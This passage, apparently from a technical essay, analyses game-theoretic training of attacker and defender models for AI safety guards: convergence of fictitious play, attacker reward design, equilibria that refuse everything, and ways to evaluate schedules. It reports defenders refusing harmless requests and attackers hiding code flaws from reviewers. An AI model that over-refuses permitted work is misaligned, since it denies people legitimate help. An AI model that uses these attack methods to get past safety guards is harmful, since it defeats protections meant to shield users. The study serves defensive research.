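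The only equilibrium is for each side to use its three strategies equally, which gives both an average payoff of 1. Suppose that both sides use fictitious play, move simultaneously, start with A1 and D2, and switch only when another strategy is strictly better. They then play each pairing for the following number of rounds:

| Pairing | A1, D2 | A1, D3 | A2, D3 | A2, D1 | A3, D1 | A3, D2 | A1, D2 |
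|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 63 | 162 | 414 |

The six pairings repeat in the same order forever, and each run of a single pairing is roughly two and a half times as long as the run before it. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is at most one round longer than the last, so the newest run makes up a shrinking share of the history and the average settles down. In this game, the newest run always grows to about 60% of the history. The value of the best attack on the defender's average therefore keeps swinging between about 1.3 and 1.7 and never approaches the equilibrium payoff of 1.

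Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran a game from the same family for many rounds and confirmed that the runs grow exponentially. Chen and colleagues note that play converges if both sides start with the same-numbered strategy. But *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) explains that play near the equilibrium spirals away towards the six-step cycle, and describes this behaviour as surprisingly robust.

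Fictitious play does converge in several classes of general-sum games, which Chen and colleagues list:

- games in which both sides have identical interests, and the broader class of *potential games*, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to switch
- games in which one side has only two strategies
- games that the players can solve by repeatedly ruling out strategies that are never worth using

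Their own theorem extends convergence to certain mixtures of competition and cooperation. The two-strategy case could be useful in practice. If a developer chooses only between a strict and a lenient guard, fictitious play converges regardless of how many attack styles there are or what the attackers want, at least when no payoffs are exactly tied.

Outside such classes, convergence is fragile. According to *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007), for almost every payoff table, fictitious play can't converge in a cycle to an equilibrium where both sides mix more than two strategies. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception because its payoffs are exact opposites, but a small disagreement between judges could mean they no longer are.

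Keeping the whole history may not be the best policy in such games. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* shows that fictitious play can fail in some games where the players want to coordinate. Rules that gradually forget the past and add a little randomness succeed there in the long run. Attackers and defenders aren't trying to coordinate, so this is only weak support for favouring recent attackers, but it shows that the case for equal weights depends on the type of game.

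### Should the attacker maximize the training loss?

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that a common way of keeping the game zero-sum weakens the attacker. In standard adversarial training, the classifier minimizes a smooth loss that the attacker tries to maximize. Suitably scaled, this loss is never lower than the error rate, so the classifier can limit its errors by reducing the loss. However, the attacker can raise the loss without causing any errors.

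Suppose a classifier chooses among ten labels, and an attacker can choose between two attacks on the same input. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier still gets the answer right, but its loss is −log 0.11 = 2.21. The second gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, so the classifier gets the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker that maximizes the loss picks the first attack, which doesn't cause an error.

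In their solution, the attacker maximizes the *negative margin*, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. This difference is positive whenever the wrong label scores higher. The attacker searches once for each wrong label and keeps the attack with the largest difference. The classifier still minimizes the ordinary loss on that attack, so the two sides now optimize different quantities. Their underlying goals are still opposed, because the attacker tries to cause errors and the classifier is trained to avoid them.

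Robey and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives accuracy under attack for the best and last checkpoints of each training run. Both attackers took ten steps per search during training.

| Attacker in training maximizes | Attack used in the test | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Ten steps on the loss | 46.7% | 39.9% |
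| Loss | APGD, which adapts its step size | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| Margin | Ten steps on the loss | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Margin | APGD | 44.3% | 44.1% |

The margin attacker prevented the decline late in training, so a developer could use the last checkpoint instead of searching for the best one, but it didn't make the best checkpoint more robust. The benefit was 5.5 points under the first attack and 1.5 under the second. Part of it may come from extra computation, because the margin attacker runs nine searches for each image. When used to test finished classifiers, the new attack gave accuracy estimates within 0.2 points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that ran for more steps with more restarts.

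The ten-label example can't occur for a guard model with two labels and a threshold of 0.5. The model's loss on a text is above 0.69 exactly when its decision is wrong, so if any attack on a request succeeds, the attack with the highest loss succeeds.

Maximizing the classifier's average loss over many texts can favor a generator that fools it less often. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.49 on every text from one generator. Every attack succeeds, and the average loss is 0.71. Another generator fools the classifier with only 10% of its texts, but the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001 on those texts and 0.99 on the rest. The average loss is 0.93, so training would favor the second generator despite its much lower success rate.

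The reward for DuoGuard's generator is −log p, but the generator learns from pairs in which one text fooled the classifier and the other didn't, which should limit this problem. Reinforcement learning can address it more directly because it needs only a score for each finished text, so the developer can give the attacker 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

### Giving the attacker its own reward

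*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) makes a different case against zero-sum training for defenders that write answers. In its method, AdvGame, the defender should comply with harmless requests and *deflect* harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain whenever the defender did either task badly, so it could win by making the defender write gibberish. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, and that the resulting defender won't be robust.

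They therefore swap the two standards. On harmful requests the attacker gains when the defender complies, and on harmless ones it gains when the defender deflects. In simplified form, the scores for a harmful request are:

| Answer | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

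The two reward schemes differ only for gibberish. A guard model that can only allow or block has no equivalent output, so AdvGame's rewards would be zero-sum for it. The argument therefore applies to language models that refuse harmful requests, and gives little reason to change the rewards for a separate classifier.

A training step goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and writes two disguised versions.
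2. The defender writes two answers to each version.
3. A judge model picks the better answer to each version by the defender's standard.
4. The judge compares the two attacks, using the better answer to each, and picks a winner by the attacker's standard. An attack that changes the meaning of the request can't beat one that preserves it.
5. Both models update, each with its own weights.

Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because judge models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving reliable scores. Each comparison produces a preferred text y₊ and a rejected text y₋, and the model that wrote them trains to minimize

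loss = −log σ(β · (log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))))

where π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under its starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β, which is 0.1 here, controls how strongly the loss holds the model near its starting point.

The models that write the texts in steps 1 and 2 use a running average of their side's recent weights instead of the newest ones, so both sides face an opponent that changes more slowly than the model in training. This resembles a schedule that favours recent opponents, except that it averages model weights instead of sampling from a pool of past models.

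The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All rows except the last give attack success rates. PAIR and GCG are adaptive attacks aimed at the finished model, and GCG produces unreadable strings.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
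| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

AdvGame let through far fewer attacks than Self-RedTeam in most rows. It did worse on DAN with the Llama model and about the same against GCG, although its training covers only readable attacks. It also answered slightly fewer disguised harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from greater caution. General ability held up well. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the Llama model's score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 with AdvGame and fell to 13.6 with Self-RedTeam.

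How much of this comes from dropping the zero-sum reward is hard to tell, because AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several other ways. Paulus and colleagues tested some of them separately on the Qwen model:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the output format but not how to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
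| Newest weights instead of running averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

The reinforcement-learning version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate rewards and separate weights. It did much better on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on the other two tests. The improvement could come from the separate weights rather than the separate rewards. Isolating the effect of the rewards would require another run of full AdvGame in which the attacker's reward is the reverse of the defender's.

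Of the three single changes to full AdvGame, switching from averaged weights to the newest weights hurt results the most on every test. This suggests that slowing down the opponent may matter more than training the attacker. But averaging also changes which of its own answers each model learns from, and that could account for the effect. It is also unclear how much averaging was done. With the stated setting of 0.95, the printed formula would give 95% of the weight to the newest model and hardly average at all, but Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 a decay rate, which usually means that 95% goes to the previous average.

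### Equilibria that cost more than they need to

If training reaches an equilibrium, changing the classifier wouldn't improve its performance against the current attacks. But a different classifier might have led attackers to choose attacks that are easier to classify correctly.

An idea from the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor makes this precise. Let w be a classifier's weights, and let a(w) be the distribution of texts that an attacker writes against it. Let h(w) be the set of classifiers with the lowest average loss on those texts. One round of latest-only training moves from w to a member of h(w). A *fixed point* is a classifier w* that belongs to h(w*), so it is a best response to the attacks written against it.

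Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such classifier exists if three conditions hold:

- The possible weights form a closed, bounded and convex set. Convex means that any blend of two allowed settings is also allowed.
- The loss is a continuous and convex function of the weights, so that a blend of two best classifiers is also a best classifier.
- The attacks change continuously as the weights change. Together with the other conditions, this stops the set of best classifiers from jumping abruptly.

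Deep networks don't satisfy the second condition, because blending the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. The third fails for an attacker that always plays an exact best response, since a tiny change in the classifier can make the attacker switch styles. When these conditions fail, there may be no fixed point, as in the three-by-three game, where none of the three classifiers is one. Mixed strategies restore convexity. A penalized generator like DuoGuard's helps with the third condition, because its output changes smoothly with the classifier's probabilities.

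Even where a fixed point exists, the theorem doesn't give a way to find it, and another classifier may have a lower loss even after attackers adapt to that classifier. In the example with costs, the defender's loss is the attack success rate plus the penalty for C1's false positives, a total of 0.42 at the equilibrium. Suppose the developer announces slightly different shares of 33%, 39% and 28%, and keeps to them. The attacker's best choice, counting the cost of A3, is then A1, which succeeds 38.5% of the time. With a false-positive penalty of 0.02, the defender's loss is about 0.405.

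This mixture isn't an equilibrium. If every attacker uses A1, the classifier's best response is C1, and a training run would move towards it. The developer gets the lower loss only by not switching to C1.

### Committing first

In what economists call a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and responds. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer applied this model to spam filtering in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), with the email provider as the leader and the spammers as followers. Safety classifiers fit the same pattern, since developers release them before attackers study them.

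If L(a, w) is the classifier's loss against attack a, the leader minimizes L(a(w), w). When the attack varies smoothly with the weights, the effect of a small change in the weights has two parts:

dL/dw = ∂L/∂w + (∂L/∂a) · a′(w)

Changing the classifier affects its loss L directly, with the attack held fixed, and indirectly, through the attacker's reaction. Alternating training and self-play account only for the direct effect. In a zero-sum game, ignoring the reaction does no harm at the attacker's best response, because the attack already maximizes L and a small change in it barely affects L. When the attacker maximizes something else, the reaction can matter. Its effect is hard to estimate for language models, since the developer has to predict how the whole attacker would change.

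The advantage of committing first also depends on knowing what attackers want. The table gives the defender's loss for three mixtures, first if using A3 really lowers the attackers' payoff by 0.06 and then if it has no effect on their payoff.

| Shares of C1, C2, C3 | Loss if A3 costs 0.06 | Loss if A3 is free |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with costs: 33%, 40%, 27% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Commitment: 33%, 39%, 28% | 0.405 | 0.453 |
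| Equal shares | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Equal shares come from ignoring the attacker's cost and assuming the attacker wants only to succeed. They give up the small gain from commitment, but they limit the loss to 0.42 whatever attackers want. Attackers' goals and budgets vary, and a developer rarely knows them well. Without good evidence about attackers' costs, the zero-sum assumption is safer for choosing what to deploy, even though it describes few attackers accurately.

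## Why are there many equilibria, and which one does training reach?

Knowing that a classifier is the defender's half of an equilibrium may say little about how good it is, because one game can have several equilibria. In a zero-sum game this does limited harm. Suppose that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, where x is the attacker's mixture, y is the defender's, and S is the attack success rate. Then

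S(x₁, y₁) ≤ S(x₁, y₂) ≤ S(x₂, y₂) ≤ S(x₂, y₁) ≤ S(x₁, y₁)

Each step holds because neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy at an equilibrium. The defender can't lower the success rate by swapping y₁ for y₂ or the reverse, and the attacker can't raise it by swapping x₁ for x₂ or the reverse. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the rates in it are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, and x₁ paired with y₂ is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this ability to pair strategies from different equilibria *interchangeability*. It lets a developer deploy any equilibrium mixture without knowing which equilibrium the attackers are playing.

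Neither property has to hold in a general-sum game. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies email filtering and treats all senders, legitimate and abusive, as a single player. The senders and the email provider therefore both want ordinary mail delivered. In the following invented example, each cell lists the senders' payoff first.

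| | Filter tuned to plain text | Filter tuned to formatted mail |
|---|---|---|
| Senders use plain text | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Senders use formatted mail | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, but the provider earns 2 in one and 1 in the other. If the provider prepares for plain text while the senders switch to formatted mail, both get nothing. Brückner and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can cause arbitrarily large losses for both sides. They conclude that playing an equilibrium strategy is rational only if there is just one equilibrium and both sides move simultaneously, know each other's costs and minimize their own.

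Games in which one side has losses that don't affect the other, such as false positives on ordinary traffic, lie in between. They have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, so their equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. But the developer's loss is the value of that zero-sum game plus whatever the attackers spend, which can differ between equilibria.

The equilibria of a zero-sum game all have the same value, but they can still differ in ways the payoff doesn't measure. If the payoff counts only successful attacks, a classifier that blocks everything scores as well as a perfect one, which is why Man and colleagues score harmless tasks separately.

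### What does an equilibrium guarantee?

Liu and colleagues base Self-RedTeam on a theorem about equilibrium defenders. In their simplified zero-sum game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a judge gives the defender a reward between −1 and 1. An unsafe response earns −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a plain refusal earns 0 on every prompt. The theorem is that an equilibrium defender is safe on every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof works by contradiction:

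1. Suppose the equilibrium defender's average reward on some prompt p is negative.
2. The attacker could send p every time, which would make the defender's overall average negative. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well for the attacker, so the defender's average is already negative at the equilibrium.
3. The defender could refuse everything and earn 0. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

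The argument needs very little from the defender's network. It only has to be able to refuse everything, which is easy to learn.

The published proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. When a language model samples its responses, as it usually does, the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a user asks how locks work. The defender gives a good answer 60% of the time, earning 1, and dangerous instructions 40% of the time, earning −1, for an average of 0.2. The defender earns only 0 on an openly malicious prompt that it always refuses, so the attacker uses that prompt and never asks about locks. This is an equilibrium, even though the defender often gives dangerous instructions when asked about locks.

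*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter concept, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it. *MAGIC* assumes that each prompt has some refusal or safe fallback with a reward of at least 0. Any response the defender sometimes gives must earn the highest reward available for that prompt, since otherwise the defender could do better by giving a better one instead. The highest reward is at least that of the fallback, so every response the defender gives has a reward of at least 0. In the lock example, the defender would have to stop giving the dangerous answer.

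The stronger guarantee requires the network to give a separate best response to every possible prompt. The theorem of Zheng and colleagues assumes that a network can choose each response independently, which real networks can't do. Training also can't check directly whether the requirement is met, since the defender learns only from prompts that somebody sends.

Both theorems define safety through the reward, so their guarantees are only useful if the reward measures safety correctly. In training, both systems give the defender a reward with two terms, one for whether its response is harmless and one for whether it was right to refuse or answer. If the terms are equal in size, a harmful answer to a harmless request earns −1 + 1 = 0, which counts as safe under the theorems' definitions. Making the harmfulness term larger than the refusal term fixes this, because the total is then negative.

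Liu and colleagues also consider a version of the game in which the defender may not refuse harmless requests, and state that their theorem still applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. The proof works if we assume that at least one permitted defender answers every prompt safely.

### Two very different defenders with the same reward

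La Malfa and colleagues point out that the game behind Self-RedTeam's theorem has equilibria of very different quality, ranging from a defender that refuses everything to an "oracle" that gives the best safe response to every prompt. A small example with one malicious prompt and one harmless prompt shows why. The table gives the defender's reward.

| Defender | Malicious prompt | Harmless prompt |
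|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal | 0 | 1 |
| Careless | −1 | 1 |

The attacker tries to minimize the defender's reward. Its best strategy against the ideal defender is to send only the malicious prompt. Both prompts give a reward of 0 against the defender that refuses everything, so the attacker has no reason to switch from sending only the malicious one. No defender can get more than 0 if only malicious prompts arrive. Both defenders are therefore part of an equilibrium, and so is any mixture of the two. The careless defender isn't, because it would get a higher reward by refusing.

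For the always-refuse case, La Malfa and colleagues restrict the attacker to policies close to a reference attacker. The reference attacker sends prompts on which no safe response earns more than a refusal. They prove that moving a fraction δ of the attacker's probability to other prompts changes any given defender's average reward by at most 2δ. In the example, an attacker that sends the harmless prompt 5% of the time raises the ideal defender's reward to 0.05, within the bound of 0.1. Refusing everything still comes within 0.05 of the best possible reward.

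Harmless traffic from a source that the attacker doesn't control breaks the tie. If it makes up 20% of prompts and the rest are malicious, the three defenders earn

refuses everything: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0
ideal: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
careless: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6

The ideal defender is now the only best response. Its advantage equals the share of harmless traffic, so with 1% harmless prompts it would be only 0.01, which training noise could easily hide. Too much harmless traffic creates a different risk if the network is too small to be ideal, because being careless scores higher than refusing everything once more than half the prompts are harmless.

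*MAGIC*'s subgame-perfect equilibrium would also rule out refusing everything, because the best response to a harmless prompt is to answer it, even if the attacker never sends one.

The tie depends on the assumption that a refusal earns 0 on every prompt. Self-RedTeam's actual reward is different because the attacker gains when the defender refuses a harmless request. If both parts of the reward have size 1, a defender that refuses everything earns 2 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, while the ideal defender earns 2 on both. An attacker free to choose would send harmless requests to the defender that refuses everything, and that defender would then gain by answering them. So the result of La Malfa and colleagues is a fair criticism of treating the theorem as a guarantee of usefulness, but it doesn't show that Self-RedTeam's training rewards a defender for refusing everything.

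### What decides where training ends up?

When several defenders earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one training reaches. That depends on details of the training that developers may not think of as choices.

The defender's starting point helps determine which equilibrium training reaches. If every training prompt is malicious, nothing directly corrects how the defender treats harmless ones, so its behaviour on them stays as it began, apart from any side effects of learning to refuse. A model that begins by answering harmless questions may keep doing so, or it may start refusing those that resemble malicious prompts.

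The training schedule also matters. Suppose the attacker in the example sends the harmless prompt in round 1 and the malicious prompt in every later round. Under latest-only training, the defender faces only malicious prompts from round 2 onwards, so refusing everything ties with the ideal defender. Fictitious play keeps the first round, so after t rounds the harmless prompt still makes up 1/t of the average, and the ideal defender scores 1/t higher than one that refuses everything. An old opponent can therefore determine which equilibrium training reaches, even if it no longer poses a threat. But the lead shrinks to 0.01 after 100 rounds, so reserving a fixed share of the data for harmless examples is safer.

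Self-RedTeam reserves such a share. Half of its training prompts are plain requests, split evenly between harmful and harmless. The attacker rewrites the other half, which has the same split.

Even so, similar training led to very different levels of refusal. The table shows the share of disguised harmless requests that each model answered in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The second Llama model is a copy with its safety training removed.

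| Starting model | Before training | Full method | Self-play without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 93.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.2% | 80.6% | 47.0% |

The two Llama models were almost equally willing to answer these requests at the start, and after training with the full method they had similar attack success rates on WildJailbreak (21% and 24%). Yet the model without earlier safety training refused three times as many harmless requests. Without written reasoning, both models refused about half of the harmless requests, although harmless prompts made up half the training data and refusing them reduced the reward. The full method also trained on ordinary conversations, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

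In *MAGIC*, reasoning had the opposite effect. When a seven-billion-parameter Qwen defender had to write out its reasoning in a fixed format, it answered 70.0% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 94.5% without the requirement. Attack success on WildJailbreak also fell, from 19.8% to 13.6%. So a training detail not directly connected to the game's payoffs can make the defender refuse more often or less often, depending on the model and the rest of the method.

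These differences don't prove that the models reached different equilibria. Self-RedTeam stops after 200 steps, and some of the models might have become more alike with further training. Developers also have to stop training at some point, so they face a similar practical problem either way.

Training can produce something close to an always-refusing defender in practice. Liu and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations instead of writing prompts. Latent adversarial training removed nearly all harmful responses, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the Llama model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. For a Qwen model, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Liu and colleagues may have tuned latent adversarial training less carefully than their own method.

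### When does a penalty leave only one equilibrium?

A penalty for drifting from a reference model can break ties that the reward leaves open. Self-RedTeam uses the initial model as its reference. The exact optimum has the same form as for DuoGuard's penalized generator, with the probability of response a to a prompt proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

where π₀(a) is its probability under the reference model, r(a) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their original ratio. If the initial model was twice as likely to offer safe advice as to refuse outright, the trained model will be as well.

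The same formula applies to a mixture of defenders. Suppose the defender in the example starts with 20% refuse-everything, 30% ideal and 50% careless, and faces only malicious prompts. With β = 0.5, the equilibrium shares are 35%, 53% and 12%. Without the penalty, any split between the first two would have been an equilibrium. The penalty is also why 12% of responses remain careless. As β approaches zero, that share disappears and the other two approach 40% and 60%, keeping their original ratio of two to three. Self-RedTeam sets β to 0.01, so hardly any careless responses would remain at the exact optimum.

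This penalty applies only to text that the model writes during training. If training includes no harmless prompts, the penalty can't directly protect the model's behaviour on them, which is another reason to include some.

In a zero-sum game, any penalty of this kind on a side's mixture makes that side's equilibrium strategy unique, however weak the penalty is. Suppose the defender had two different equilibrium strategies, y₁ and y₂. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so both would be best responses to the same attacker x₁. Because the penalty is strictly convex, an equal mixture of y₁ and y₂ has a smaller penalty than the average of their penalties, while its success rate against x₁ equals the average of their success rates. The mixture would therefore beat both, which is impossible if they are best responses.

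That argument concerns mixtures over a fixed list of strategies and doesn't carry over to the weights of a deep network.

In a general-sum game, a weak penalty may not be enough. Take a version of the email example in which both sides can adjust gradually. The filter's setting w and the senders' format x each range from −1 (formatted mail) to 1 (plain text), with

filter's cost = (ρ₁/2)·w² − k₁·w·x
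senders' cost = (ρ₂/2)·x² − k₂·w·x

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the penalties for moving away from the middle, and k₁ and k₂ set how much each side gains from a match. Let k₁ = k₂ = 1. The filter's best response is w = x/ρ₁ and the senders' is x = w/ρ₂, each cut off at −1 and 1.

With weak penalties of ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0.5, there are three equilibria: both at 0, both at 1 and both at −1. If the two sides take turns and the filter starts at w = 0.1, x moves to 0.2, w to 0.4, x to 0.8, and then both go to 1. If the filter starts at −0.1 instead, both end at −1, so a small difference in the starting point decides which equilibrium they reach. With ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 2, the only equilibrium is at 0, and both sides approach it from any start.

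The equilibrium is sure to be unique if

ρ₁ · ρ₂ > ((k₁ + k₂)/2)²

When the interaction is zero-sum, k₂ = −k₁ and the right side is 0, so any positive penalties will do. The more the two sides' interests overlap, the stronger the penalties must be. To see why the condition works, write G for the pair of slopes (ρ₁w − k₁x, ρ₂x − k₂w), which show how fast each side's cost rises as that side changes its own choice. The condition guarantees that for any two different points a and b,

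(G(a) − G(b)) · (a − b) > 0

If a and b were both equilibria, neither side could lower its loss by moving from a towards b or from b towards a. Adding these conditions gives the opposite inequality, so there can't be two equilibria.

Brückner and colleagues prove a result of this type for a filter that gives each message a score by multiplying its features by weights. The filter's cost is a weighted sum of its losses on the messages plus ρ₁ times a penalty on its weights. The senders' cost is a weighted sum of their own losses plus ρ₂ times a penalty for altering the messages. At least one equilibrium exists, without any randomization, if

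- both losses are smooth, convex functions of the score
- both penalties are smooth and curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere
- the possible weights and the possible altered messages each form a closed, bounded and convex set.

The equilibrium is unique if, in addition,

- both losses have the same curvature at every score
- the penalties are strong enough that ρ₁ρ₂ > τ² · C / (λ₁λ₂)
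- the penalty for altering one message doesn't depend on how the senders alter the others, or else both sides give each message the same weight.

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties, and C is the sum over all messages of the filter's weight times the senders' weight. τ is the largest possible size of half the sum of the two losses' slopes, and it corresponds to (k₁ + k₂)/2 in the small example. It is small when the two sides have nearly opposite goals, because the slopes then nearly cancel.

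For example, suppose the filter uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)), where z is the score and y is the correct label, and the senders use its mirror image, log(1 + e^(yz)). The curvatures are equal and τ is at most 1/2. With equal weights on all messages and standard squared penalties (averaged over messages for the senders), the strength condition holds if ρ₁ρ₂ is above 1/4. The filter then needs a ρ₁ above 0.25 if altering messages is heavily penalized (ρ₂ = 1), or above 2.5 if it is lightly penalized (ρ₂ = 0.1).

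Equal curvature is the most restrictive requirement, and Brückner and colleagues call it crucial. A game would violate it if the attacker's gains followed a quite different curve from the developer's losses. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that violates them may still have a single equilibrium.

Even specialists can get uniqueness wrong. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) claimed to identify conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. It split a matrix into a sum of two parts and showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, which doesn't guarantee the same for their sum. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (4, 1) both have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has the eigenvalues 6 and −2.

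A guard model trained by adjusting all the weights of a deep network doesn't meet the 2012 conditions, because its loss isn't convex in those weights. A developer could come closer by freezing the network and training only a final linear layer on its features. The set of possible attacks would still be a problem, because a point halfway between the features of two texts may not correspond to any text. Brückner and colleagues argue that letting the attacker use these in-between points typically makes the filter more defensive than necessary, though less so than planning for the worst case.

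A unique equilibrium can also be worse for both sides than the equilibria it replaces. In the small email example, each side has a cost of −0.75 at either matching equilibrium when the penalties are weak. Strong penalties make the outcome predictable by removing both of those equilibria, but each side's cost at the single equilibrium is then 0.

### When the only equilibria are mixed

Brückner and colleagues' proof that an equilibrium exists requires a smooth, convex loss. If the losses instead depend on the number of mistakes, they jump at the threshold, and there may be no equilibrium unless the two sides randomize.

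*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example, adapted here to a safety classifier. Each input is a number. Half the inputs are harmless and sit at 0. The rest are harmful and split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1 and wants to cause as many errors as possible, including false positives. The defender has two classifiers, one that blocks everything below −0.5 and one that blocks everything above 0.5.

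The attacker moves all the harmful inputs to 0, where both classifiers allow them, and can move the harmless inputs to −1 or to 1. Every decision is wrong if it picks the side that the classifier blocks, and half are wrong if it picks the other side. The attacker wants to pick the blocked side and the defender wants to prevent that, so whichever sides they choose, one of them would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both to choose a side at random, which gives an error rate of 75%.

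Pinot and colleagues had already shown that some randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one. Meunier and colleagues argue that the attacker has to randomize too, and prove that the minimax equality then holds for their general game. The game therefore always has approximate equilibria, to any desired precision, even if it has no exact one.

Whether the defender needs to randomize also depends on which classifiers it can choose from. Suppose the defender in the example can also use a classifier that blocks everything. Its error rate is 50% whatever the attacker does, because it is wrong only about the harmless half of the inputs. If the attacker moves every input to 0, no classifier can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, so none can do better than 50%. Blocking everything is therefore an equilibrium strategy without randomization, and it has a lower error rate than the mixture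 of the two more selective classifiers.

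## How can one tell whether a schedule made the classifier robust?

The easiest number to watch during training is the newest attacker's success rate against the newest classifier. It can fall because the classifier improved, or because the attacker became weaker, settled on a few tactics that the classifier now recognizes, or stopped learning. *Peer Pressure* describes this ambiguity as a basic difficulty of training both sides together, since the defender's reward keeps rising after the attacker stalls.

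Attackers' success rate against the current defenders can stay flat while both sides improve, if they improve at about the same speed. This happened in the main experiment of *Peer Pressure*, where attackers hid security flaws in code and defenders reviewed it. The attackers' success rate against the current defenders stayed near 14% for 1,000 steps. Over the same period, their success rate against the original defenders rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%.

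### A test procedure

A developer who wants to compare two schedules, such as latest-only training and a weighted pool, can proceed as follows:

1. Give every schedule the same compute budget, counting the attacker's training, the classifier's training and any cross-play tests that the schedule needs.
2. Run each schedule several times with different random seeds.
3. Set each final classifier's threshold so that all of them block the same share of a fixed set of harmless requests, and keep that threshold in the remaining tests.
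4. Within each run, test every saved attacker against every saved classifier, on tasks that neither side trained on.
5. Attack the final classifiers with whole families of attacks that were absent from training.
6. Freeze each final classifier and train fresh attackers against it, all with the same stated budget.

Several runs of each schedule are necessary because the results depend heavily on chance. In *Peer Pressure*, repeated runs of one method differed by a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. With that much variation and three runs per schedule, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. Twelve runs each would reduce the standard error to 0.6. Some runs also collapse, for example because the defender accepts nearly everything, and reporting only the best run would hide how often this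 happens. The full method collapsed in 1 of 12 runs, but in 5 of 12 without the steps that keep its population of attackers and defenders varied.

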